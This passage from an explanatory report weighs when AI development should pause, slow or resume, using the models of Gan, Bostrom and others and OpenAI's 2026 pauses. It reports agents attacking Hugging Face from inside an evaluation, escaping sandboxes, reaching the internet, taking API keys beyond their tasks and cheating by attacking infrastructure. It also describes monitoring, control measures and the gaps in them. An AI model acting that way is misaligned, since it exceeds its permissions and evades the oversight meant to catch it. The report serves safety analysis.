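| Hazard in the upper half of the capability range | three quarters | Gan's assumption |
| Growth of compute | doubles every 6 months | Gan's assumption |
| Speed-up of AI research by the end, for the same compute | 10 times | Gan's assumption |
| Compute for capability research, safety and customers | 50, 5 and 45 percent | Gan's assumption |
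| Safety learning that needs no dedicated compute | half | Gan's assumption |
| Knowledge gained per month, m | 0.0861 | fitted to the 40 percent |

The source is a working paper by an economist at Texas A&M University. He used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulation code, and says he checked all its output.

### What the model can still tell a decision-maker

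Although the 40 percent is circular, the formula gives a break-even point that doesn't depend on it. A month of pause is worthwhile if m is greater than w ÷ A, which at the start of the scenario is 0.00235 ÷ 1.386, or about 0.0017. Safety research would have to be about 50 times less productive than Gan's fitted value implies before an early pause stopped lowering risk. This margin depends on the first system being fairly safe, and would shrink to about 5 times if that system's hazard were ten times higher.

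The 75 percent figure affects how much a pause achieves more than whether to pause. Gan scales all hazards up or down together, so the ratio of w to A stays the same whatever the overall risk. With the same productivity, a 12-month pause at the start would lower a full-speed risk of 25 percent to about 10, 10 percent to about 4, and 5 percent to about 2. The pause removes about 63 percent of the cumulative hazard in each case, but the chance of catastrophe falls by 35 percentage points for someone who puts the full-speed risk at 75 percent and by 3 points for someone who puts it at 5. These two people may reasonably disagree about whether the reduction justifies a year's delay.

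What happens to the compute during the pause makes a large difference:

| What happens during a 12-month pause at the start | m | Value of the first month, v | Risk afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability research's compute moves to safety research | 0.186 | 0.255 | 15 percent |
| Safety research keeps its usual pace | 0.086 | 0.117 | 40 percent |
| All compute serves customers | 0.043 | 0.057 | 57 percent |
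| Safety knowledge stops growing | 0 | −0.002 | 76 percent |

Gan gives the first two results, and the others follow from the same formula. The first row is the 60-point fall from the discussion of transfer. That fall requires 11 times as much compute for safety research, but researchers learn only 2.16 times as fast because Gan assumes diminishing returns. The third row still shows a benefit because Gan assumes that half of safety learning, such as studying systems already in use, needs no dedicated compute. If that assumption is wrong, a pause that gives all compute to customers has a result like the one in the last row, where a year of waiting only adds exposure.

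A regulator or company considering a pause should therefore ask who will do safety research during it, and with what resources, before asking how long it should last. A twelve-month pause achieves far more in the first row than in the third.

The formula counts no losses from a pause other than catastrophe. Gan reports lost services separately and does not convert them into risk. In one version, a company gives all its compute to safety research for a year, then follows its original path with safety research back at its usual share of compute. Its customers lose 4.7 percent of the value they would have received over five years, but 51 percent of the value over the first two years. Other writers count a much larger loss, the deaths that advanced AI might have prevented.

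### Weighing a safer launch against the risks of waiting

Gan credits Binder (2021) with an earlier form of the trade-off. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, summarizes Binder's model as a balance between background risk, which accumulates while people wait, and the one-off risk of launching superintelligence. In this model, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard.

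For example, suppose a launch today has a 90 percent chance of going well, and a year of research would raise this to 91 percent, a proportional gain of 1.1 percent. Waiting is worthwhile if the chance of some other disaster during the year is below 1.1 percent. This background hazard comes from things like wars and engineered diseases, so unlike Gan's w, it does not fall as AI safety improves. The proportional gain from further research shrinks as success approaches certainty, so if the background hazard stays constant, waiting eventually stops being worthwhile.

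Bostrom's basic model has the same structure, but the background hazard is ordinary death. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, modeled as a constant death rate of 2.5 percent a year. He also assumes that if superintelligence arrives safely, medicine lowers everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. The launch risk falls by a fixed proportion each year as safety research advances. The aim is to maximize expected years of life.

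If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, these assumptions justify a risk of up to 97 percent, because a 3 percent chance of 1,400 years is worth slightly more than 40 years. If a successful launch added only 20 years to life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent.

When waiting is possible, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(death rate before launch − death rate after) ÷ (death rate before launch + r),

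where r is the continuous rate at which safety research lowers the risk. If research cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, r is 0.105 and the launch should happen at a risk of about 19 percent. If research cuts it by half each year, r is 0.693 and the figure is about 3 percent. The length of the delay is the time that the risk takes to fall that far.

### Why very fast and very slow progress both shorten the delay

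The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give the best delay for a range of starting risks and rates of progress. The last two columns below add refinements Bostrom introduces later.

| Yearly cut in launch risk | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% | 50%, future years discounted at 3% | 50%, discounted, life after launch twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
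| None | launch now | launch now | launch now | never launch | launch now |
| 0.1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 142.3 years | launch now |
| 1% | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years | 29.1 years | launch now |
| 10% | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years |
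| 99% | 9.5 months | 11.9 months | 1.1 years | 11.9 months | 10.6 months |

In the basic model, with a starting risk of 50 percent, the best delay is longest when safety progress cuts the risk by 10 percent a year. If progress is much faster, the risk is soon low and there is little reason to wait longer. If progress is only 1 percent a year, the first year of waiting lowers the launch risk by half a percentage point. But about 2.5 percent of people die during that year, and half of them would have survived an immediate launch. Waiting therefore loses about 1.25 points of survival to gain half a point. At 10 percent a year, the gain is 5 points, so waiting is clearly better.

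When progress is fast, at 90 percent a year, the best delay stays between 1.3 and 1.9 years in every column. The result for slow progress depends much more on Bostrom's other assumptions. If people discount future years of life by 3 percent a year, the centuries of extra life count for much less, and slow progress leads to the longest delays instead of the shortest. With a starting risk of 50 percent and progress of 0.1 percent a year, the best delay is then 142 years. The short delays return if life after launch is twice as good as life before it.

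Slow progress therefore does not by itself show that a pause is pointless. Anyone who cites slow progress to argue for an early launch also relies on an estimate of how long and how good life would be afterwards.

The basic model also fits the threshold view better than the rate-race view, because it assumes a single launch and no further danger from AI if that launch succeeds. Adding a 1 percent chance of catastrophe in every year after launch approximates a rate race, and it cuts life expectancy after a successful launch from 1,400 years to about 93. With a 50 percent starting risk and progress of 10 percent a year, Bostrom's formula then gives a best delay of about 14 years instead of 9.4. If the continuing hazard reaches about 2.4 percent a year, life expectancy is no higher after launch than before it, and the formula gives no reason to launch at all. The case for accepting a large risk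 at launch is therefore weaker on the rate-race view, because a successful launch no longer secures the long life that justified the risk.

### Whose lives the calculation counts

Bostrom's delays are short largely because he takes a person-affecting ethical perspective, counting only the interests of people who already exist. From an impersonal perspective, people who might live in the future also count, so extinction would be far worse than the deaths of everyone now alive. Bostrom leaves that analysis for later work.

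The best delay depends heavily on the aim. With a starting risk of 50 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, Bostrom's table gives a delay of 9.4 years, which brings the risk at launch down to 19 percent. If the only aim is for humanity to survive, as in Binder's form of the trade-off, ordinary deaths no longer count against waiting. With a background extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year, chosen here for illustration, the same arithmetic then gives a best delay of about 38 years and a risk at launch of just under 1 percent.

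People now alive would also disagree about how long to wait. With the same starting risk and progress, Bostrom's formula gives a best delay of about 4 months for someone with 10 years left to live and nearly 13 years for someone with 60 years left. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor generally have more to gain from an early launch, so a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off would shorten the delay.

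One of the critics commenting on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that counting years of life, even adjusted for quality, ignores much of what living people want, such as for their children to have happy lives or for the world not to end. The critic also thought that Bostrom's main analogy, risky surgery, replaces the patient's own choice with a planner's calculation, and predicted that people would quote the paper as a general argument for acceleration.

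Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thinks it may be one component of a more plausible view and so is worth working out separately. He agreed that concern for children favours waiting, but said that people also have parents they would like to save. He said that a wish for the world not to end belongs in the analysis of extinction risk that he had set aside, and that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform a patient's decision while leaving it to the patient. He accepted that the predicted misuse of the paper was plausible.

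Another critic argued that the view would have led earlier generations to gamble everything on remote chances of immortality, and that humanity would probably have died out long ago. A defender answered that most people do care mainly about those now alive, and cited falling birth rates. But having fewer children does not show that people don't care whether humanity has a future. The historical objection also exposes a gap in the calculation, which gives no weight to later generations and so would let every generation take the same gamble. Bostrom's figures are best read as the answer for people who care only about those now alive. Anyone who also gives weight to future generations should expect the best delay to be longer.

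### Pauses that go wrong

Both models assume that a pause works. Bostrom says explicitly that his results do not imply any particular policy, and he lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Work might move to less scrupulous developers or into secret programmes. An exemption for national security might shift it to the military, where alignment work might be less competent. A government might build a powerful enforcement apparatus and keep it, or a temporary pause might become permanent. A pause that comes too early might seem pointless and make people less willing to accept a later one.

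Some of these effects fit into Gan's formula. A pause that drives away safety researchers lowers m, and one that leaves dangerous systems in worse hands raises w. The formula doesn't cover other effects, such as a slide towards totalitarian government, so a decision-maker has to weigh them separately.

A rough calculation shows how likely a pause can be to go wrong and still be worth attempting. It makes the worst-case assumption that a pause that goes wrong always ends in catastrophe. Gan's figures put the risk of catastrophe at 75 percent without a pause and 40 percent after a good one. Someone who accepts them should prefer the pause unless its chance of going wrong is above 58 percent. Someone who thinks a good pause would lower the risk from 10 percent to 4 should reject it if that chance is above about 6 percent. The lower a person's estimate of the danger from AI, the more confident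 that person needs to be that the pause will be well run.

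## Choosing when to pause and when to resume

A developer or government that can take only one long pause must choose when to take it. Safety knowledge gained in an early pause protects people during more of the development that follows, and waiting is fairly safe while the systems in use are weak. A late pause lets researchers study stronger systems, from which they may learn more, and leaves less time for their findings to become outdated.

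### How much the start date matters

The hazard rate during a pause is small at the start of Gan's takeoff period but reaches about 0.60 a month by the end, even after 18 months of safety research at the usual pace. At that rate, one month of waiting carries a 45 percent chance of catastrophe. When a pause starts later, less hazard also remains for new safety knowledge to reduce. A pause that keeps safety research at its usual pace raises the risk if it starts after month 15.9. The cut-off is month 16.7 if compute moves from capability research to safety research, and month 14.8 if all compute serves customers.

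These dates assume that the danger ends with the takeoff period, which suits the threshold view. On the rate-race view the danger continues, so even knowledge gained at the end of the period can reduce later hazard. With constant productivity and full transfer, the value-of-a-month formula adds the same benefit to every start date. An early pause is then still best, but a late one is more likely to be worth taking. In Gan's simulations, too, rules that delay development late in the period can be worthwhile when danger continues afterwards.

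Gan also tests the two arguments for waiting. In each case below, a company pauses for 12 months, moves its compute from capability research to safety research, and then follows its original path at its original pace. Without the pause, the risk of catastrophe is 75 percent.

| Productivity of safety research by the end of the period | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best time to start | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once | Fall in risk at the best time |
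|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | At once | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times as high | All | At once | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Unchanged | Half | Month 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Three times as high | Half | Month 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Waiting makes a real difference only in the last row, where productivity triples and half of early knowledge is lost. Even there, the gain is just 3.1 percentage points, because capability rises slowly at first. By month 9.2 capability has covered less than a fifth of its range, so safety research is only about 22 percent more productive than at the start. Knowledge gained then also fades less, so a month of research gives about 39 percent more protection against the final system than it would have at the start. A company that waited for the full tripling would pause when a very dangerous system was already running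 and almost no hazard was left to prevent.

Whether it is best to start the pause immediately depends on how long takeoff lasts. If takeoff lasts 36 months at full speed instead of 18, losing half of early knowledge is enough by itself to move the best start to month 21.3. Starting immediately is still best if productivity is constant and all knowledge carries over.

A limit on monthly hazard can also change which pause is best. Suppose a regulator allows a hazard of at most 0.15 a month, with productivity and transfer as in the last row of the table. Only pauses that start between months 13.5 and 15.8 keep the hazard within the limit throughout. After an earlier pause, the company has too little lasting knowledge to protect the final systems, and by month 15.8 the hazard has reached the limit. The best permitted start, month 13.5, lowers the risk by 43.2 points. Under the stricter limit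 in Gan's main scenario, 0.0492 a month, no 12-month pause works, because even a pause that started immediately would have to last 35.5 months.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom makes the strongest case for a late pause in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He recommends moving quickly to artificial general intelligence (AGI), then pausing briefly before deploying it fully, a strategy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He doesn't define AGI precisely, but the term roughly means AI with the general abilities of a human.

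His argument depends on when safety research makes the most progress. He divides the path to deployment into phases:

| Phase | Length | Safety progress | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Until AGI is ready to deploy | Moderate | Researchers can study only weaker systems |
| 2a | Weeks to months | Very fast | They can test and modify the real system |
| 2b | About a year | Fast | The easiest problems are gone, but advanced AI tools help |
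| 2c | Several years | About as in phase 1 | Having the real system only makes up for the harder problems that remain |
| 2d | Indefinite | Very slow | Only fundamental research remains |

As an invented example, suppose that launching AGI as soon as it is ready carries a 20 percent risk. Safety research then cuts the risk at a rate of 90 percent a year for three months, 50 percent a year for the following year, and 10 percent a year after that. After 15 months the risk is down to 5.6 percent, and under Bostrom's basic formula, without discounting, that is the best time to launch. Spending the same 15 months in phase 1, at 10 percent a year, would have lowered the risk only to 17.5 percent. If the starting risk were 80 percent, the best pause would last about three years.

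Bostrom's scenarios also usually favour pauses of months or a few years once AGI is ready. Speeding up phase 1, where possible, often improves the result. In one case, AGI would be ready in five years by default, but the best launch date is 1.3 years from the start. As with his other results, anyone who also gives weight to future generations has less reason to hurry.

Gan and Bostrom disagree most about the harm of holding a powerful system back. In Bostrom's model, researchers study AGI in a constrained environment during the pause, and the main harm is ordinary deaths. He finds that even if weapons or wars made possible by nearly finished AGI doubled the death rate during this phase, the best pause would be only modestly shorter. In Gan's scenario, the system itself becomes the main danger, and near the end a single month of waiting could be disastrous. Hurrying and then pausing therefore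 requires containment that works. The attack on Hugging Face is a warning, because OpenAI's agents carried it out from inside an evaluation that was supposed to contain them.

Bostrom's model has a single point at which to pause, which fits the threshold view. On the rate-race view, each much stronger system might bring a burst of safety progress, because researchers would have something new to study. A short pause after every large gain in capability, as Karnofsky describes, would then make better use of these bursts than one long pause.

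### Starting at automated coding, or now

A middle course is to wait for a specific milestone. In the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, Kokotajlo's group uses "pacing" to mean delaying the arrival of AI above a given capability, whether by a pause or a slowdown. The group is confident that aggressive pacing should begin at roughly the Automated Coder, the point at which companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up using AI. Gan's takeoff period begins at the same point.

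The group cares most about slowing the later part of the takeoff period, when moving too quickly is most dangerous. Extra time is also most valuable then, because smarter AI systems can help with alignment and governance. Pacing that starts before the Automated Coder mainly delays that milestone and adds less time to the takeoff period, so it is a poor use of delay if most of the risk comes later.

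Some members of the group think starting aggressive pacing today would clearly be good in expectation, and others think it would be neutral or weakly good. Part of the disagreement is about forecasts, since members' median dates for the Automated Coder range from 2027 to 2030. All members support trying a moderate version now so that governments and companies learn how to do it.

They favor starting early partly because a planned late pause might never happen. A government might change its mind, or more dangerous milestones might pass before people agree that the Automated Coder has arrived. In Gan's scenario, if agreement takes six months, a pause planned for month 9.2 begins at month 15.2. By then capability has passed the halfway point, and without a pause the takeoff period would end in less than three months.

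Even a small chance that a later pause will be cancelled can outweigh the advantage of waiting. In the last row of Gan's table, a pause at month 9.2 lowers the risk by 47.9 points, and an immediate pause lowers it by 44.8. If an immediate pause is certain to happen and a cancelled one achieves nothing, waiting is better only if the later pause has more than a 94 percent chance of going ahead, and few political plans are that reliable.

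Anthropic's experience is a reason to doubt commitments to pause. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic had committed to pause training if its models' capabilities surpassed its ability to control them. Anthropic rolled back that commitment in February 2026, citing what happens when one developer pauses alone. It still paused its higher-risk training environments later that year, so a developer may also pause without a binding promise.

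### Compute overhang

A compute overhang is computing power that builds up during a pause and allows faster progress when the pause ends. Companies can keep building data centres during a pause on frontier training, and researchers may keep improving algorithms. Bostrom warns that the advances after a pause could be explosive and riskier than steady progress. People would also have had less time to learn from weaker systems. In an extreme case, a pause might last until dangerous systems could run on consumer hardware, where nobody could control them.

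The AI Futures Project compares unused compute to dry tinder. It considers this problem more serious for international agreements, which might last years or decades, than for a domestic pause, which it expects to gain about a year at most.

Gan shows that an overhang can also lower risk, even if safety research is useless. In the earlier calculation, a year's pause that produced no knowledge raised the risk from 75 to 76 percent because the company resumed at its original pace. But in Gan's scenario, compute quadruples in a year. If the company uses all the extra capacity available for capability research, a 12-month pause at the start delays the end of the takeoff period by only about 5 months.

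During the pause, the company operates a fairly safe system, which adds 0.028 to cumulative hazard. Afterwards it spends less time operating each of the more dangerous systems, which reduces cumulative hazard by 0.201. The risk of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points, to about 70 percent. The benefit disappears if the pause starts at month 12.8, because the company then spends the year operating a much more dangerous system. Starting the pause later than that raises the risk.

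This result assumes that the step hazard of a capability gain is the same however quickly the gain comes. That assumption is wrong if developers who move faster miss more warning signs. After the pause, the company advances between 35 and 100 percent faster than it otherwise would have. If this extra speed raised total step hazard by 25 percent, it would cancel the benefit of the pause. If the step hazard of each gain rose in proportion to speed, the pause would increase the risk of catastrophe to about 78 percent.

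When safety research does work, rapid catch-up has another disadvantage, because researchers have fewer months to learn before each new system arrives. In Gan's scenario, an immediate 12-month pause that gives extra compute to safety research leaves a 15 percent risk if development then resumes at its original pace. A similar pause starting at month 1.5 leaves a 20 percent risk if development then resumes with the full research share of compute. The later start may explain part of the difference.

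A limit on research compute after the pause can remove the overhang without destroying any chips. Once compute has quadrupled, 12.5 percent of it gives capability research as much compute as 50 percent did before. A regulator could therefore let the company resume with 12.5 percent of its compute in capability research and require that share to follow the same schedule as it would have without the limit. Every later milestone would then arrive a year late, at the original pace. The regulator would have to enforce the limit after the pause, when the company would have the most to gain from breaking it.

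### Other ways a pause could backfire

Some of Bostrom's objections apply even if a campaign for a pause fails. If nobody heeds the warnings and no catastrophe follows, the people who gave them may lose credibility. Leading companies might join forces to play down the danger and marginalize safety researchers. Attitudes to AI could become so polarized that institutions can no longer pass careful policy, and some campaigners might turn to violence. A campaign that stresses the strategic importance of AI might intensify competition between countries.

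A pause that causes a recession could make people less hopeful about the future and increase conflict over limited resources. A recession is less likely if companies can still earn money from existing systems. The AI Futures Project's simplest proposal would preserve their income by requiring them to spend all their compute on serving outside customers during the pause. But this would leave no compute for safety research, and Gan's figures show how much protection would be lost without it.

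Bostrom worries that a premature pause will make people resist the next one, while the AI Futures Project expects early pacing to set a precedent and teach institutions how to do it well. Both outcomes are plausible. A modest trial with a published purpose and a clear end would probably damage public trust less than a long pause based on predictions that later look mistaken. Bostrom also acknowledges that even a failed campaign for a pause could increase funding for safety research or make governments prepare more seriously.

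None of these objections shows that all pauses are harmful. They are strongest against a long pause that a government imposes before most people see a danger. They are much weaker against a company that stops a training run for two weeks because its agents have just broken into another company's systems.

### What to require before resuming

On the threshold view, development can resume at any speed once safety knowledge, S, reaches the fixed level S\*. On the rate-race view, S must meet the level that present systems require, R, and there must also be a reason to expect S to keep up with R. The reason could be faster safety research or a limit on the speed of capability growth. If neither is available, the decision to resume should include a date for stopping again.

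The earlier hypothetical race between R and S shows how to set that date. The surplus from a two-year pause lasted four years because R then grew by 5 units a year more than S. If R might instead grow by 10 units a year more than S, the surplus could run out in two years, so a cautious regulator would review the position before then. A developer that resumes because its safeguards are adequate today, without estimating either rate, does not know how long they will stay adequate.

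The AI Futures Project proposes a pause that lasts only until measures are ready to govern renewed training, such as limits on the compute that goes into capability research. This is close to a rate-race condition, because work resumes under rules that keep it slower than before. The pause can therefore end before researchers have solved alignment, provided that these rules are ready.

A decision-maker also has to interpret test results. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes a model in which AGI is ready but nobody knows how dangerous it is. The risk that a launch would be catastrophic is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, and the system's chance of failing a safety test equals that risk. The average risk starts at 50 percent. By Bayes' rule, passing one test lowers it to about 20 percent, and failing one raises it to about 80 percent.

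Researchers repeat the test each time they have reduced the risk by another fifth. The best plan is therefore a rule for responding to results, with no fixed launch date. Repeated passes lead to an early launch and repeated failures to a longer wait. Bostrom notes that such tests can identify a terrible system but rarely separate a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. They are also worthless if the people in charge will not change their decision whatever the results. A pass is weaker evidence if the system can tell it is being tested.

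### OpenAI's August pause

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026. Other developers may have kept advancing frontier capability during these pauses, but they still show how a developer decides to stop and start again.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for the pause announced on 18 August. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and early evidence suggested that Astra might reach the Critical level of cybersecurity capability. For two weeks, the company paused reinforcement learning (RL, training that rewards a model for good results) on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned RL run for longer.

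OpenAI's slowdown could be the first time a frontier developer has committed to slowing one of its own models because of cybersecurity concerns, according to Axios. But OpenAI says that some research resumed under stronger controls while other work remained paused. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also shifted resources towards safety.

OpenAI used the time to isolate the environments in which its models run code and to restrict their internet access. It designed the new controls so that a single compromised task or service would not give a model unauthorized access. It also began testing these controls continuously with simulated attacks. Some safety research may also have been delayed, because many tasks could not resume until OpenAI had moved them to more secure environments, though it moved safety and alignment work first.

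OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. If an apparent violation of a critical security boundary raises an alert, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the inference compute of the work it covers.

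OpenAI would start the largest run only after it had done smaller-scale training and evaluations, checked that its safeguards worked, and gathered more evidence of alignment. It did not say how much evidence would be enough. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the run restarted on 28 August, after the new safety and security requirements were in place. Some smaller experimental runs remained on hold.

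*Path to Astra* also reports encouraging evidence about Astra's behaviour. In simulated tests based on the July attack, OpenAI set very hard tasks and gave each model a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding infrastructure. With safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 percent of tests and Astra in none. Astra also never tried to get round an automatic review that had refused one of its actions. But Astra had a 19 percent failure rate in the test built after its training, so a score of zero on one test is weak evidence that a system has met the bar.

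The large run was also meant for future versions of Astra. Good results from the present model are relevant to those versions only if its alignment carries over. OpenAI cannot settle this with a threshold test before a run, because those versions do not exist yet.

### OpenAI's September pause

The second pause began on 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета* also links the pause to a growing number of reports of out-of-control agents. Shortly before the pause, news emerged that agents collecting data from US government websites had gone beyond their tasks. They had found developers' API keys, which give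 software access to a service, on the Department of Education's site.

This pause covered internal use of frontier models as well as RL training, so it addressed state hazard too. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and configuration errors in OpenAI's own services. These weaknesses let them escape their environments, move between systems, reach the internet and communicate with one another across barriers.

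OpenAI repaired the flaws, barred internet access, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed on 1 October after 11 days. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. That doesn't rule out a more difficult route. The finding also depends on how well the test agents searched, and later models may search better.

Outside checks were incomplete. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, announced on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. One could have allowed agents to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two organisations had not verified the repairs. So when OpenAI's training was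 running again in late October, the evidence that this was safe still came largely from OpenAI.

### Did the pauses meet a fixed bar?

OpenAI ended both pauses after completing a set of repairs, which resembles the threshold view, but its reasoning is closer to a rate race. The company says its safeguards must stay ahead of growing capabilities, and it expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, so that protection improves as the models do. If that happens, S could grow faster and keep up with R. But stronger models also make stronger attackers, and OpenAI did not base either restart on a measurement of which side was improving faster.

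OpenAI's need for a second pause so soon after the first could mean that the safety bar rose as its models improved, as in a continuing race, or that the company resumed in August before meeting even a fixed bar. The second explanation is plausible because a configuration error could expose a weaker model's environment too. OpenAI could test this by giving an older model the same opportunity to escape. If the older model also escaped, the August repairs were probably incomplete; otherwise, rising capability is the more likely cause.

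If OpenAI missed a repair, it needs better checks before the next restart. If stronger models keep finding escape routes that earlier ones could not, it needs to repeat its break-out tests with each new model and slow training whenever repairs take longer than the advances.

### Safety cases before training continues

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed safety cases as a condition for continuing training. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Developers would have to adapt them from deployment to training, because a case for continuing training has to cover a system whose abilities nobody knows yet, as well as the environment in which it will learn.

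The AI Futures Project's plans for outside risk assessment suggest what such a case might contain. Assessors would judge a company's risk over a specified future period rather than wait to see what happens, because a single failure could be irreversible. They would ask what the company would do if a training run produced a more capable model than expected, or if it caught a model seeking unmonitored access to its data centre. They would also need confidence that managers would follow those plans when stopping was expensive.

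On the threshold view, a convincing safety case for one sufficiently capable system might be enough for its successors too. On the rate-race view, each safety case should have a stated capability limit and expire when training passes it. Developers would then have to argue that the next stage is safe before reaching it, while they could still stop.

The value of a safety case depends on the people who judge it. The AI Futures Project warns that companies will press assessors to accept that their systems are safe, and that a focus on near-term risk may give companies too little reason to fund long-term alignment research. Before training resumes, assessors would therefore need independent access to the company's systems and time to verify repairs. METR and Redwood had not finished that work three weeks after OpenAI's second pause ended.

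## Slowing capability work instead of stopping it

In a slowdown, capability keeps rising, but the same gains take more months. Gan gives an accounting identity for the effect on risk. If safety knowledge gives no protection, cumulative hazard over the takeoff period is

H = ∫ h(C) × t′(C) dC + ∫ k(C) dC,

where t′(C) is the number of months the company spends per unit of capability at level C. The first integral is state hazard and the second is step hazard. A slowdown raises the first, because the company spends longer at each level, and leaves the second unchanged. A pause puts all the extra months at a single level.

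To include safety research, we can multiply both terms at each capability level by e^(−S), where S measures how much researchers know about safety when capability reaches that level. Slower progress adds exposure but also raises S, so it lowers risk only if the rise in S outweighs the added exposure.

The hypothetical advance described earlier, with a state hazard of 0.01 a month and a total step hazard of 0.10, had a cumulative hazard of 0.22 over one year and 0.34 over two. If the company advances steadily and safety research removes a constant proportion of the hazard each month, that proportion must be about 10 percent before the two-year schedule is safer, assuming the danger ends with this advance. If later advances add a hazard of 1.0, and the new knowledge reduces that hazard too, 1 percent a month is enough. Slowing one advance is therefore easier to justify on the rate-race view,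 provided that the knowledge transfers to later systems, because much of the benefit comes from researchers knowing more when those systems arrive.

### The argument that slower progress is riskier

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, use similar accounting to argue that faster progress usually makes humanity safer. They study technology as a whole. In their simplest model, the hazard at any time depends only on the level of technology, so cumulative risk is the hazard at each level multiplied by the time spent there, summed over all future levels. If the total is finite, moving faster lowers it, even when the next few levels are more dangerous than the present one. If the total is infinite, catastrophe is certain, and a temporary acceleration doesn't change that, but a permanent one can sometimes make the total finite and survival possible. Stopping permanently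 makes catastrophe certain, because the hazard stays at its current level forever.

They also expect richer societies to give up more consumption for safety, so that risk rises and then falls as technology advances. In their example, the hazard today is 0.1 percent a year, and humanity has about a 65 percent chance of surviving in the long run. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

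The argument assumes that everything affecting risk speeds up or slows down together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety improves over time regardless of technology. Hazard is the level of technology divided by (1 + t)², and technology grows as (1 + t)^k. If k is 0.75, the total hazard over all time is 4 and the chance of survival is about 2 percent. Slower growth, with k at 0.5, halves the total hazard and raises the chance of survival to about 14 percent. If k is 1 or more, the chance of survival is zero.

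If AI capability work slows while safety research continues at its usual pace, the situation is closer to the counterexample than to the main model. The argument for speed is therefore strongest when a slowdown would also hold back safety research, for instance because researchers learn most from new systems.

Whether step hazard is independent of speed also matters. Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard per month vary with the pace of progress raised to a power, ζ. At ζ = 1, speed makes no difference to total step hazard, as in Gan's identity. Going faster increases the total when ζ is above 1 and reduces it when ζ is below 1. At ζ = 2, halving the pace halves the total step hazard.

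With ζ = 2, the best length for the hypothetical advance is the one at which the monthly state hazard equals the monthly step hazard. If the state hazard is 0.01 a month, that length is about 11 months, so a two-year schedule is too slow. If the state hazard is 0.002 a month, the best length is about two years. A slowdown that is wise with a fairly safe system can therefore be harmful if the system is dangerous.

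In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), a revised version published a year later, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and may easily be high. 2PM's business newsletter article *Strategy* (2026) quotes their qualification that this rate can be finite if hazard rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments. The rate stays above zero as long as any state risk exists. 2PM concludes from this that pausing merely increases exposure. That goes too far, because a temporary slowdown can be useful even when a permanent growth rate of zero would be disastrous.

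In the 2024 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that they are not arguing against regulating the use of risky technologies. Much of the benefit they find from growth arises because growth leads to strict regulation sooner. They assume that policy is optimal, and warn that the benefit may shrink or reverse if it isn't.

### A stop on capability improvement

The effect of a slowdown depends on where the extra months fall and what researchers do with them, so the design of the rule matters. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project set out four options, which it would introduce roughly in order of difficulty, using only one of the middle two.

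The simplest option is a temporary stop on improving frontier models, including models that companies use only internally. A regulator could require companies to spend all their compute on serving outside customers. All the extra time is then spent at the capability level where progress stops, so the risk during that time depends on how dangerous systems at that level are.

Auditors would mainly have to confirm that the compute serves customers. They wouldn't have to decide what counts as safety research, because the rule allows no compute for it. Companies could still generate training data before the stop to use afterward, and their staff could keep finding ways to run models more efficiently.

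A stop makes sense on the threshold view if researchers know nearly enough about safety and can finish the work with little compute. In a rate race, a stop only postpones the problem unless companies resume under rules that change the rates, as the AI Futures Project intends.

### Minimum shares of compute

The next option requires a company to use at least, say, 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers and 25 percent for published safety research. That leaves at most 5 percent for capability research. The company can keep earning money, and safety researchers get far more compute than the 5 percent that Gan assumes they have at full speed.

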